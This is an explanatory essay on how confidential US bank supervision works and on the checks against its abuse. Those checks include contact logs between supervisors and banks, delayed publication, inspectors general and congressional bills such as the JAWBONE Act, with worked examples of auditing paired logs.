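# Contact logs, delayed publication, inspectors general and Congress as checks on confidential supervision

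## How confidential bank supervision works and what it can hide

In bank supervision, public officials continually examine a bank's loans, capital, management and controls and press the bank to fix the problems they find. Unlike regulation, which sets rules for all banks, supervision deals with one bank at a time, and mostly in private.

Three federal agencies do most of the bank supervision in the United States. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, supervises national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, examines most state-chartered banks. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises the state banks that have joined it, the holding companies that own banks, and foreign banks operating in the country, according to the law firm K&L Gates. The OCC supervises 986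 institutions and the FDIC supervises 2,700, according to their joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (August 2026).

The law keeps most of what passes between these agencies and the banks secret. Examination reports, ratings, letters and related communications are "confidential supervisory information", which belongs to the supervisor even when it is in the bank's own files. Secrecy protects banks from panics and lets both sides speak frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing when an official pressures a bank for a purpose not found in any statute, or is too lenient with one. There are four kinds of check: logs of contacts between supervisor and firm, publication after a delay, investigation by inspectors general (watchdogs inside the agencies), and access for Congress and its auditors. How well they work also matters for AI, because a public overseer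 of AI developers, with confidential access to their systems and some power over what they do, would have to keep similar secrets and would face the same temptations.

### From a remark to a public order

An OCC examiner might notice that a bank has put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The mildest written response is a "supervisory observation", an informal note to the bank's executives which must state that they need not act on it. *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), an OCC manual for examiners, bars the examiner from demanding a plan, tracking the bank's response, or escalating merely because the bank did nothing. But the facts behind the observation can still count towards the bank's rating, a confidential score from 1 (best) to 5, and the examiner may informally suggest a remedy. Bankers may feel pressure to follow a non-binding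 suggestion when it comes from the people who set their bank's rating.

The next step is a matter requiring attention, a written, confidential criticism that the supervisor expects the bank to correct. The joint OCC and FDIC rule, in force since 2 November 2026 according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), narrows the grounds for one to a breach of banking law or a departure from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The departure must have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be one that examiners could reasonably expect to do so or to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The bond-heavy bank would probably meet this second test. The OCC and FDIC argue that throughout 2022 examiners could have foreseen a considerable rise in interest rates and criticised a bank exposed to it. They had in mind Silicon Valley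 Bank, which failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026).

A matter requiring attention is a single concern that an examiner sets out in a letter to the bank. The letter gives the concern's root cause and likely consequences, the correction the OCC expects, and management's commitment to make it, with dates and the people responsible. The two agencies insist that the bank must act, but they concede that failure to act is not in itself an "unsafe or unsound practice", the statutory ground on which they could order the bank to act. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, describes such communications as informal but often "de facto mandates", and the agencies' own account does not really contradict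 this.

If the bank delays, the OCC will generally seek a memorandum of understanding, a private agreement that resembles a public order in form and content. Under the OCC's manual for this stage, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2026), the memorandum is not legally binding, but a board that fails to honour it gives the agency strong evidence for harsher action. With narrow exceptions, the bank may not reveal even that the memorandum exists.

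Secrecy ends at the next step, the cease-and-desist order, which is called a consent order when the bank's board agrees to it. A federal court can enforce the order, a breach can bring fines, and a wilful breach is grounds for putting the bank into receivership. A bank that contests the order gets a notice of charges, a hearing before an administrative law judge and an appeal to a federal court of appeals. A consent order stays secret until the last party signs it, when it becomes public. In a contested case the public usually learns sooner, because the OCC typically posts the notice of charges. But the statute lets the agency delay or withhold publication in exceptional circumstances.

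Publicity and legal protection therefore both come only with the most formal measures, which the OCC prefers to avoid. It instructs staff to use the least intervention reasonably necessary and generally to let banks fix a problem before escalating. This is a sensible way to supervise banks, but it means most persuasion happens through informal supervisory contact, meaning any communication by which a supervisor tries to change a firm's conduct without a formal, published order. Outsiders could not read the OCC's manual on matters requiring attention until the OCC (2026) first published it in August 2026.

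### Who owns the secret

A bank does not own the contents of a critical letter from its supervisor. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, confidential supervisory information "remains the property of the Board", and nobody who holds it may disclose it without the General Counsel's prior written permission, unless the rules provide otherwise. The OCC's current rule is similar. A bank may share the information with its own directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors, and in some cases consultants, where business requires it. It must ask permission before sharing it with almost anyone else. The rule also refers to the federal statute against stealing government property. In a proposal to loosen these rules, the OCC (2026) admitted that the hint of prosecution had discouraged banks from even asking for permission.

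Under that proposal, a bank could share the information without approval with six groups: affiliates, service providers, candidates for senior posts, possible merger partners, those partners' US lawyers and consultants, and non-profit bodies that aggregate data or represent banks. The FDIC proposed similar changes in June 2026, with comments on both proposals due by 5 October (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). None of the six groups includes the press or the public. A bank that closed an account on a supervisor's advice also could not explain why to the customer, because the OCC's definition of "service provider" expressly excludes customers.

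An outsider might instead ask the agency. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request federal records, subject to listed exemptions. Exemption 8 covers information contained in or related to examination, operating or condition reports that a supervisor of financial institutions prepares or uses. The words "related to" make the exemption broad. The Federal Reserve defines confidential supervisory information by reference to the exemption and includes whatever it creates or obtains to further its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement activities. FOIA exemptions generally allow an agency to withhold a record but do not require it to, so the supervisor has a choice about publication that the bank lacks.

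In court the obstacle is the bank examination privilege, which judges developed to protect frank exchanges between examiners and banks. Every federal circuit recognises it, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*. The privilege belongs to the agency, so a bank can neither claim it nor waive it. It covers examiners' opinions, recommendations and deliberations but not plain facts, as Presnell on Privileges (2013), a legal blog, explains. The agency must show that a record falls within the privilege, and a judge may read the record privately to decide. The burden then shifts, and the party who wants the record must show good cause, in the procedure that the American Bar Association's *Ten Key Points About the Bank Examination Privilege* describes. Courts usually weigh five things:

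- how relevant the record is
- whether other evidence would serve
- how serious the case is
- what part the government plays in it
- how far disclosure would make officials timid in future

In the leading case, *Subpoena Served Upon Comptroller of Currency* (1992), shareholders suing a bank holding company sought examination reports and the examiners' notes of interviews with bank staff. The district court ordered the agencies to hand over what they had already given the company, along with the factual parts of the notes. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that the privilege does not cover facts and required a balancing of interests for the rest. Balancing often favours the agency. For instance, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of New York weighed the worry that employees would censor themselves and found no good cause to release a largely deliberative report.

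Defenders of this secrecy argue first that disclosure could cause bank runs. A bank makes long-term loans with money that depositors can withdraw at any time, so a depositor who reads about a problem has reason to withdraw before others do, even if the bank could have fixed it within a month. The OCC adds that customers, investors and business partners might all abandon the bank, that examiners would soften their criticism if they expected the public to read it, and that banks would volunteer less information. Competitors could also gain an unfair advantage from seeing a bank's current operations. These concerns have merit, and a supervisor that depends on banks to reveal their own weaknesses has more to lose from a leak than one that can find them without help.

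The category of confidential supervisory information is too broad. Disclosing a rating or an unfinished loan review could plausibly start a run. Disclosing a request that a bank stop serving a lawful industry would rarely frighten depositors, yet such requests are sent in the same letters and get the same protection. The OCC now accepts part of this criticism, writing that its framework "generally over prioritizes confidentiality" and hinders government accountability.

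### Two abuses that leave the same silence

Secrecy can hide pressure that goes beyond supervisors' statutory purposes. Congress gave supervisors power to keep banks sound and lawful, but an official may be tempted to use it against an industry or a cause that no law forbids. Supervisors could long justify such pressure by citing "reputation risk", the idea that an unpopular customer might endanger a bank's good name. In April 2026 the OCC and FDIC published a final rule removing reputation risk from their supervisory programmes, according to Traders Union's *U.S. bank regulators remove reputation risk references from 15 guidance documents*. The dispute over the FDIC's pause letters, which confidentially asked banks in 2022 and 2023 to halt or not to expand crypto-related activity, concerns the same kind of power.

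Most critics cite Operation Choke Point. In 2013 the Department of Justice began investigating banks and payment processors that handled money for merchants it suspected of fraud, reasoning that fraudsters cannot collect money without access to the payment system. It issued more than 50 subpoenas. In 2011 the FDIC had published a list of some thirty merchant categories that it associated with high-risk activity, including payday loans, ammunition and pornography, though many of the businesses in them were lawful. Payday lenders complained that banks were dropping them under pressure from examiners, and sued the three supervisors in 2014. The department's defenders could point to real frauds, and to a North Carolina bank that paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored them. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and the department declared the operation over in 2017. When the FDIC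 settled the lenders' suit in 2019, it acknowledged that certain employees had acted inconsistently with its policies. Congress and the FDIC's inspector general investigated separately.

The opposite abuse is undue leniency, when a supervisor never sends a warning, closes one too soon, or never turns one into an order. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers, as Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, reported the following month. Depositors had not known about any of them. The supervisors may have been slow rather than favouring the bank, but secrecy makes it hard to tell which while there is still time to act.

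In February 2026 the Comptroller of the Currency, Jonathan Gould, wrote to bank chief executives that the OCC was reviewing its outstanding matters requiring attention to align them with the administration's focus on material financial risk. The public learned of the letter because reporters obtained it for Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026). Closing matters that concern only paperwork would help both banks and examiners, but closing any that are early signs of failure could cause losses for depositors and the insurance fund. Outsiders can read the published standard but not the supervisory letters to banks, so they cannot tell which kind of matter the OCC is closing.

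Supporters and opponents of the joint rule also describe letters that the other side cannot inspect. The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal. One supporter wrote that expansive use of matters requiring attention had moved decisions from public rulemaking into private, bank-by-bank supervision. Opponents feared that examiners would be unable to step in early. The OCC and FDIC side with the supporters, though both concede that a narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks, which they think is unlikely.

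Banks are best placed to report an abuse, but they have little incentive to do so. The agency that made the improper request will rate the bank again, rule on its merger applications, and decide when it has fixed its outstanding faults. The OCC and FDIC acknowledge that they have often kept matters open for a prolonged period after a bank had fixed the problem. Meanwhile, the bank may be paying outside consultants several hundred dollars an hour. So it is rarely worth challenging the agency over one unwelcome customer.

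A bank can appeal within the agency, and the OCC's *Bank Appeals Process* (2026) proposes new procedures for appeals of "material supervisory determinations". An examiner's informal remark is arguably not such a determination, so the bank may be unable to appeal it. Banks also complain collectively through their trade associations. The OCC's proposed exception for non-profit bodies could help by letting banks give those associations the actual documents in confidence. It would do little about leniency, because banks don't complain about it.

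### Where persuasion becomes coercion

Improper pressure often harms third parties, such as a lender, publisher or campaign group that a bank or insurer drops. American constitutional law gives some of them a claim. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor notices naming titles it thought unfit for the young. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but it thanked him in advance for his cooperation, mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity, and told him that the police had the list. An officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what he had done. The distributor withdrew the books and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was censorship, because people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats".

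In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the rule to financial supervision. Maria Vullo headed New York's Department of Financial Services, which oversees insurers and state-chartered banks. The NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that after a school shooting in 2018 she told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that her department would overlook other infractions if Lloyd's stopped underwriting gun groups. If that is true, she combined the two abuses by offering leniency in exchange for obedience. The Court held unanimously that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment. An official may criticise a group and urge others to shun it, but not in a way that, read in context, a listener could reasonably take as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress the group's speech. Lower courts look at the official's words and tone, her power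 over the listener, whether the listener heard a threat, and whether she mentioned adverse consequences.

The victory was partial, since in July 2025 the federal appeals court in New York held Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The doctrine also protects only speech, so it doesn't help most people who lose a bank account. The payday lenders in the Choke Point suit had to argue instead that the agencies had denied them due process.

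Evidence is a larger difficulty. Every item on the lower courts' list concerns what passed between the official and the firm, and a plaintiff must allege enough of it to survive a motion to dismiss before a court will normally order anyone to produce documents. The Rhode Island publishers had a distributor who could show the notices and testify about the policeman. The gun group could cite public guidance letters, a press release and published settlements alongside its account of the private meetings. A bank's former customer must first suspect that the government was involved, and typically has only a letter closing the account. The bank is not allowed to say what its supervisor told it, and Exemption 8 will probably defeat a FOIA request. A plaintiff who survives the motion to dismiss has helpful precedent. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw,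 that a related privilege for officials' deliberations does not apply to a suit that depends on proving the government's intent.

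## Logging contacts between supervisors and firms

A contact log, a dated record of communications between supervisor and firm, would give such a plaintiff something to start from. A rule would fix what officials must enter and when. *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case from outside banking, illustrates the need for such a record. Five social media users and two states alleged that federal officials had pressed platforms into censoring users. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the platforms' restrictions were likely traceable to it. Jill Hines, a health activist whose Facebook posts questioned official COVID-19 guidance, had the strongest evidence of any plaintiff, but the Court called even her link "tenuous". The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *Government transparency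 is critical when it comes to fighting censorship* that this standard is hard to meet when officials apply pressure in private. It adds that recent cases came to light only through leaks from the companies and Elon Musk's decision to publicise government requests.

With a log, Hines would have known which calls to ask about, but she might still have lost the case. A record of a call does not prove that the call changed anything, and Facebook had its own reasons to restrict posts about the pandemic.

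### What goes into an entry

A logging rule first has to define which contacts require a written entry. Requiring one for every contact would fill the log with calls about parking and meeting rooms, especially at the largest banks, where examiners work on site and talk to staff all day. Requiring one only for "pressure" would leave officials to judge whether their own conduct qualified. A reasonable compromise is to collect the basic facts of every contact automatically from phone systems and calendars, and to require a written entry whenever an official asks a firm to do, stop doing or reconsider something.

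Each entry should list the people involved, the date, the request, its legal basis and any consequence the official stated or implied. The table below shows an invented example in which an FDIC examiner has telephoned a bank that holds accounts for three payday lenders, which are legal businesses in the bank's state.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Trigger | Request that the bank reconsider a business relationship |
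| Date and channel | 4 March, 10:15 to 10:27, telephone; the examiner placed the call |
| People | Examiner-in-charge and the bank's chief compliance officer, both by name; nobody else on the line |
| Request | "Take another look" at the three lenders' accounts before the end of the month |
| Legal basis | Duty to monitor for suspicious transactions; the examiner alleged no violation |
| Consequence stated or implied | None stated; later in the call the examiner mentioned that the bank's rating review starts in May |
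| Entered | 5 March, 16:40, by the examiner |
| Bank's own entry | Filed 5 March; describes the request as "exit the accounts" |

The line on consequences is the hardest to fill in honestly, because the examiner has to judge how her own words sounded. It is safer to have her record anything else said in the same conversation about ratings, pending applications or open criticisms, and let someone else judge how it sounded. Courts consider much the same facts when deciding whether an official has made a threat. In the example, the examiner and the firm also disagree about what she asked for. Neither is necessarily lying, but an investigator can now ask both about that specific disagreement.

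A short deadline for writing an entry matters because, once a dispute has begun, people remember a call less well and in ways that favor their own side. This deadline can be separate from any publication date. An examiner could have two days to write an entry that the public sees years later or not at all.

An agency that holds the only copy of its contact log can alter it. Tamper-evident logs let an auditor detect any later change or deletion, but they can't reveal a call that nobody entered. To find missing calls, someone outside the supervisory staff has to compare the log with phone records, calendars, emails and the firm's files, much as the Justice Department's inspector general has checked FBI surveillance applications against the files meant to support them. There also has to be a penalty for leaving contacts out of the log.

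### Rules already in force

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, has one of the stricter rules in use for logging contacts. In "permit-but-disclose" proceedings, which include most of its rulemakings, an outsider may lobby commissioners and staff privately but must then file a public memorandum, within two business days for an ordinary meeting. The memorandum must list everyone who took part and summarise the data and arguments, generally in more than a sentence or two. The FCC can fine or otherwise sanction people who break the rule.

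Here the visitor must write the summary, and the visitor wants something from the agency and has good reason to obey its rules. The officials who attended can see whether the summary leaves anything out. Even so, the FCC had to tighten the rule in 2011. Until then, visitors had to describe a meeting only if they had presented data or arguments not already in their written filings, which left them to decide what was new.

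The FCC's rule covers only people trying to persuade the agency about a proceeding. If a commissioner calls a broadcaster to complain about a comedian and no proceeding is involved, nobody has to file anything. The drafters were worried about firms influencing officials, but bank supervision also needs a record of officials influencing firms.

The White House's regulatory review office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), has worked under a similar rule since 1993. Outsiders often ask to meet OIRA staff about draft regulations that agencies have sent for review. Executive Order 12866 requires OIRA to keep a public log of these meetings and calls, listing the dates, participants and subjects. OIRA must also invite the agency that wrote the draft to any meeting, so agency staff can witness the discussion. The order does not require OIRA to record what anyone asked for,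 and it expressly creates no right to sue over a breach.

Even this thin log made possible a count that nobody could have done from memory. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that favours stronger regulation, used it to study a decade of meetings and found that industry had sent about five people for every one from a public-interest group. A bigger problem than the log's thin contents was when the disclosure requirements began to apply. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body that works for Congress, reported in 2003 that OIRA could have its greatest effect on a rule in informal discussions before the agency formally submitted it. OIRA interpreted the order's disclosure requirements as not covering that stage, so officials could comply in full while much of the important bargaining went unrecorded.

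Any log also depends on officials using channels that someone can search. Under the Federal Records Act, a federal employee who does government business on a private account must copy the message to an official account when sending it, or forward it within 20 days. An intentional breach is grounds for discipline. The rule is weak because the agency normally learns of the private message from the person who sent it.

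Messages on official devices can also be lost. In 2025 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the securities markets, reported that avoidable errors by the agency's technology staff had erased nearly a year of text messages from the government phone of its former chair, Gary Gensler. While Gensler was chair, the SEC imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on financial firms that had failed to preserve their employees' messages. Agencies face no comparable penalty, and it is hard to see how they could, since taxpayers would pay it.

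### The FDIC's empty reports

The closest thing to a contact log in bank supervision came out of Operation Choke Point. Members of Congress had been complaining since August 2013 about pressure on banks to drop lawful lenders, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *The FDIC's Role in Operation Choke Point* (2015). In January 2015 the FDIC sent banks a public letter, *Statement on Providing Banking Services* (2015), encouraging them to assess customers individually instead of refusing whole categories. In an accompanying release, the FDIC said that examiners must give written notice whenever they direct a bank to drop a customer. The detailed instructions were in an internal memorandum that Politico obtained, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr. The FDIC itself set them out four years later in the *Statement of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, which it issued to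 settle the payday lenders' lawsuit.

Under this policy, an examiner may not use "informal suggestions" to recommend closing a deposit account or to criticise how a bank manages the risks of its accounts. Any criticism goes into the written report of examination. A recommendation to close an account needs the regional director's written approval before it reaches the bank, and regional staff and lawyers must vet it before it goes into the report. The examiner must give the supervisory basis, including any specific law she believes someone is breaking, and reputation risk alone is not enough. By the 15th day after each quarter, regional directors report all such recommendations, with reasons, to the FDIC's board.

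That covers most of what a log needs: a trigger, contents, a legal basis, a deadline and a reader senior to the author. By May 2019, after 17 quarters, the regional directors had reported no recommendations.

Perhaps the policy worked, and examiners stopped telling banks whom to serve. After Choke Point, few of them would have wanted to be singled out next. But the board would have received the same empty reports if examiners had kept pressing banks informally, because an examiner who broke the rule that way would hardly have reported it. The reporting rule also covered only deposit accounts, and a supervisor can discourage a line of business without asking a bank to close any, as the FDIC later did with its pause letters on crypto. The seventeen empty reports are weak evidence that the pressure stopped, unless someone checks them against the banks' own records of why they closed accounts.

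The FDIC's inspector general seems to have doubted that a memorandum would be enough. In September 2015 the office urged the agency's leaders to keep repeating the new policies until they became part of the supervisory culture, and promised to follow up, as Bolar (2015) reported in *Inspector General Report Finds Agency's Role in Choke Point 'Limited'*. The 2019 settlement added a way for outsiders to test the record. A customer who suspects official pressure can complain to the FDIC's ombudsman, its inspector general or the chairman's office. If the FDIC investigates and finds that its staff broke the policy, it will notify the bank, which may tell the customer. This is a rare exception to the rule that banks cannot disclose what their supervisors said. The process still depends on a customer suspecting pressure, and the FDIC decides whether its own staff were at fault.

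More recently, supervisors have relied on prohibition. The OCC and FDIC's 2026 rule on reputation risk also bars examiners from requiring or encouraging banks to drop customers over their political, social, cultural or religious views, according to the law firm Spencer Fane. The word "encouraging" extends the ban to informal remarks, which cause most of the problems, but enforcing it will still depend on someone having a record of what was said.

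### Bills that would require a record

Congress has considered putting the FDIC's policy into law. Under the proposed Financial Institution Customer Protection Act of 2017, a federal banking agency that asked a bank to close an account, "formally or informally", would have had to do so in writing and justify the request, citing any law it believed the customer or bank was breaking. The bank would normally have told the customer the reason, and the agency would have reported the number of such requests to Congress each year. The bill was not enacted. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, regards this as a missed chance to stop later pressure on banks. Senator Thom Tillis released a discussion draft in October 2025 that takes up part of the idea. The law firm Winston & Strawn says the draft nominally limits when a regulator may require a bank to close a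 specific account.

The more detailed logging proposals concern speech. Their drafting is also useful for banking because they deal with officials who pressure private firms out of public view.

FIRE's model bill, the *Social Media Administrative Reporting Transparency (SMART) Act* (2024), is short and strict. Whenever a federal employee or contractor contacts a platform about content or the platform's policies on it, the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the White House, would have to publish an entry within 72 hours. The entry would include:

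- the agency, the platform and the date
- the content at issue
- a copy of any written message, or a description of an oral one
- the purpose of the contact and any working relationship behind it
- the statutory authority for making it

The requirement to cite a statute is the best feature, because an official who cannot name one has to notice that before she calls. But the President and Vice President are exempt, and the draft sets no penalty for omitting an entry. Its 72-hour deadline for publication would also be far too short for a bank with a problem it could still fix.

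Senator Rand Paul's *Free Speech Protection Act* (2025) covers the President and Vice President. Every 90 days, each agency would report all communications between its employees and representatives of online platforms or media organisations, except those about a few crimes such as child exploitation and drug trafficking. The White House would publish the reports within five days. Each report would list the names and titles of the people involved, but an agency would have to give a date and explanation only for communications that it admitted had broken the bill's ban on censorship.

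The penalties also discourage officials from logging unlawful contacts. An official who broke the ban would face discipline up to dismissal, a civil penalty of at least $10,000, and the loss of federal pension rights and any security clearance. Failing to log a contact carries no separate penalty. Suppose an official has made an unlawful request and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that anyone will discover it if she leaves it out of the log. Counting only a $10,000 fine, logging the request costs her $10,000, while omitting it costs her $2,500 on average. An extra penalty for the omission would have to exceed $30,000 to make logging cheaper. The bill would also presume liability in a lawsuit once a plaintiff showed that the official had communicated with the platform about the plaintiff's statement, which gives even an innocent official a reason to keep her log vague. The Senate had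 not moved the bill out of committee by June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' page on the *Free Speech Protection Act*.

A separate bill by Senator Eric Schmitt would add descriptions of agencies' contacts with online services to the periodic reports that inspectors general already write. It has been in committee since January 2025, according to congress.wiki.

The *JAWBONE Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Ron Wyden, has advanced furthest and has the most complete logging scheme. "Jawboning" is slang for officials pressing private firms informally, and the bill would let people sue over coercion aimed at broadcasters, online services and AI providers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for keeping the records. At least every 120 days, agencies would send a central portal the dates and contents of their communications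 about what these firms publish or allow, along with the names, employers and contact details of those involved. A public website would summarise each communication and identify every request for a change in content, "whether implied or express". Officials could redact what FOIA exempts, but they would have to mark the exemption used and restore the text once it no longer applied. The leaders of two congressional committees would get the unredacted record at least once a year.

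Under the bill, inspectors general would also audit the records at least every two years and check whether agencies had wrongly left communications out. A firm could file a complaint through the website, with protection from retaliation, and the complaint would reach the agency's inspector general and Congress within 15 days. Banks largely lack such a way to complain, though it would yield information only when a firm chose to use it. As introduced, the bill did not require agencies to state a legal basis for each contact, and it set no penalty for an incomplete log.

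Its largest gap is the exception for lawful investigations and enforcement, which applies to the log as well as to the ban. If Congress copied that wording into a banking bill, a supervisor could argue that almost any examiner's call was part of enforcing banking law, and so log very little. A better bill would keep the exception for the ban but drop it for the log, and send sensitive entries only to the inspector general.

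Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10 in September 2026. A proposal by Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, to remove both the portal and the references to AI providers failed 15 to 13. She argued that an Energy Department employee who asked a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium could be sued, because no federal law sets standards for AI and the enforcement exception would therefore not apply. Cruz disagreed but promised to work on the AI provisions. Her objection has some force against the ban, at least where the employee's agency has power over the company, but is much weaker against the log. An official with a good reason to make that call should be able to write it down, and the text already excludes classified information. The bill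 will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Requests that nobody makes

All of these rules require a record of what officials ask for. A lenient supervisor asks for too little, so even a perfect log of that supervisor's requests would show nothing improper.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York supervises several of the largest American banks on the Federal Reserve's behalf. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report blamed the institution's culture more than the information it had. Staff told him that they feared contradicting their bosses, that decisions waited for consensus, and that examiners stationed at a bank came to defer to it. One said that this happened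 within weeks of arrival. An examiner who defers in this way never raises her concern, so there is no record of it.

The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, in 2011 to examine legal compliance at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, and dismissed her seven months later. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, parts of which the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made public in 2014. In the recordings, her colleagues discussed a deal in which the Spanish bank Santander paid Goldman to hold some shares for a time, which would make Santander's capital look stronger. The senior official on the Fed's Goldman team called it "legal but shady". The supervisors had planned to challenge Goldman, but barely did so when they met with the bank. Afterwards, one of them worried that pressing harder might discourage Goldman from sharing information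 in future.

A contact log would not have captured the important facts about that meeting. An honest entry might have said that supervisors asked about the transaction, the firm explained it, and no request was made. The supervisors had arrived with doubts and left without acting on them, but this appeared only in talk among the officials.

Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to soften the finding and that she lost her job for refusing. The New York Fed denied this and said it had fired her for poor performance. Goldman pointed to its existing policies. A federal judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 on legal grounds, without deciding who was right. The tapes don't settle the dispute either, since a superior may overrule a new examiner because she is wrong.

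A log could still capture part of this if it also covered decisions inside the agency. Whenever someone weakened or dropped a proposed finding, the entry would record who proposed it, who changed it and why. That would have helped with the conflicts dispute, where Segarra had proposed a finding, but it would do little for the examiners Beim described, who had learned not to propose one. Identifying such examiners takes interviews, or a second team to examine the same bank afresh.

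### Keeping two logs

When officials do make requests, the simplest way to catch missing entries is to have the firm keep a log too. Suppose a supervisor and a bank should both record the same 100 contacts, but the supervisor omits 20% and the bank omits 30%. If an omission by one makes an omission by the other no more or less likely, 6 contacts (20% of 30%) will be missing from both logs, and an auditor who compares the logs will find the other 94.

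The auditor can also estimate how many contacts are missing from both logs. Of the supervisor's 80 entries, 56 also appear in the bank's log, so the bank seems to record 70% of contacts. The bank's log has 70 entries, which suggests about 100 contacts in all. The two logs together list 94 different contacts, so about six are missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked.

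The method depends on the two sides' omissions being independent, but both sides may want to hide the most important contacts, either because the bank fears its supervisor or because the two have struck a bargain that suits them both. The table shows what happens to the 100 contacts as more of the omissions coincide, with the supervisor still omitting 20 and the bank 30. In the middle row, both sides deliberately leave out the same 10 sensitive contacts, and their other omissions are due to carelessness.

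| Pattern of omissions | In both logs | Supervisor's only | Bank's only | In neither | Auditor's estimate of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 56 | 24 | 14 | 6 | 100 |
| Both hide the same 10, otherwise independent | 62 | 18 | 8 | 12 | 90 |
| Every contact the supervisor omits, the bank omits too | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, a fifth of the contacts are missing from both logs, and the auditor's estimate doesn't reflect this. The logs also match better, with only 10 mismatches when the omissions overlap completely, compared with 38 when record-keeping is careless but honest. An agency that rewarded its staff for matching logs would therefore favor shared omissions over honest mistakes.

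Two logs therefore work well against forgetfulness and one-sided concealment, but poorly against fear or collusion. The remedy is a third source that neither side writes by hand, such as phone records, building passes or calendar data. If such a source independently caught half of all contacts, the 20 missing contacts in the last row would fall to about 10. It would show only that a contact took place, but an auditor could then ask both parties why neither had logged it. Regulators could also promise leniency to whichever side first reported a hidden contact, as competition authorities do with cartel members. A bank would need a good deal of protection before it reported the agency that sets its rating.

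### Whether logging makes supervisors timid

Many people who know bank supervision well would dislike this. Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's regulatory work after the financial crisis, argued in *Bank Supervision and Administrative Law* (2022) that supervision is a continuing exchange in which examiners must act on judgement before they can prove there is a problem. If courts and lawyers held each step to the standards of formal regulation, examiners would hesitate and banks would contest more. Lev Menand, a law professor at Columbia, goes further in *Why Supervise Banks?* (2021). On his account, the government lets private banks create most of the money supply, and discretionary oversight is part of what they accept in return. Written rules can't anticipate every way a bank might abuse that privilege, so supervision has to involve more than citing rule breaches.

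Barr's 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure provides evidence for this. Federal Reserve staff described pressure in the preceding years to reduce burdens on banks, meet a higher burden of proof and demonstrate due process before acting. They spent time collecting evidence while the bank's position got worse. The FDIC's empty reports may be further evidence. A policy that requires a regional director's signature and a legal review could have deterred some examiners from raising concerns about an account that was moving stolen money.

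Advocates of due process reply that unrecorded discretion has already done damage. Greg Baer and Jeremy Newell, then at a trade association for large banks, argued in *How Bank Supervision Lost Its Way* (2017) that examiners had come to enforce secret expectations, often about paperwork and compliance rather than solvency, that banks had no practical way to contest. The association's members stood to gain from weaker supervision, but the complaint could still be right. A customer who loses an account because of an official's hint also has no part in the exchange that Tarullo values and no chance to respond.

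Both sides tend to treat as one the three duties that the FDIC combined in a 2015 policy: writing the request down, justifying it, and getting permission first. The permission requirement is the most likely to make examiners timid, because it delays action and lets a cautious superior veto the request. An examiner who makes five requests a day and spends five minutes writing down each one afterwards would use 25 minutes, around 5% of an eight-hour day. That is not trivial, but it is less than many examiners already spend on working papers.

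Requiring a justification falls in between, and its effect depends largely on what the form accepts. If the legal-basis field requires a specific violation, Tarullo's fear is well founded. An examiner worried in 2022 about a bank's long-term bonds might have kept quiet because the bank had broken no rule. If she can enter "safety and soundness: exposure to rising interest rates, no violation alleged", she can raise the concern right away. An examiner pressing a bank to drop a gun shop as a customer would still have to come up with a basis to enter in that field.

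## Making a secret log hard to alter

If an agency keeps the only copy of its contact log, someone there can change an entry later. For example, an examiner who wrote "no violation alleged" in 2022 might want to make the entry firmer after the bank fails. Publishing every entry the day it is written would prevent this, but it would also end the secrecy that banks and examiners rely on. The agency can instead publish a short code for each entry. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but it stops matching them if anyone changes a word.

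### Committing to a record without showing it

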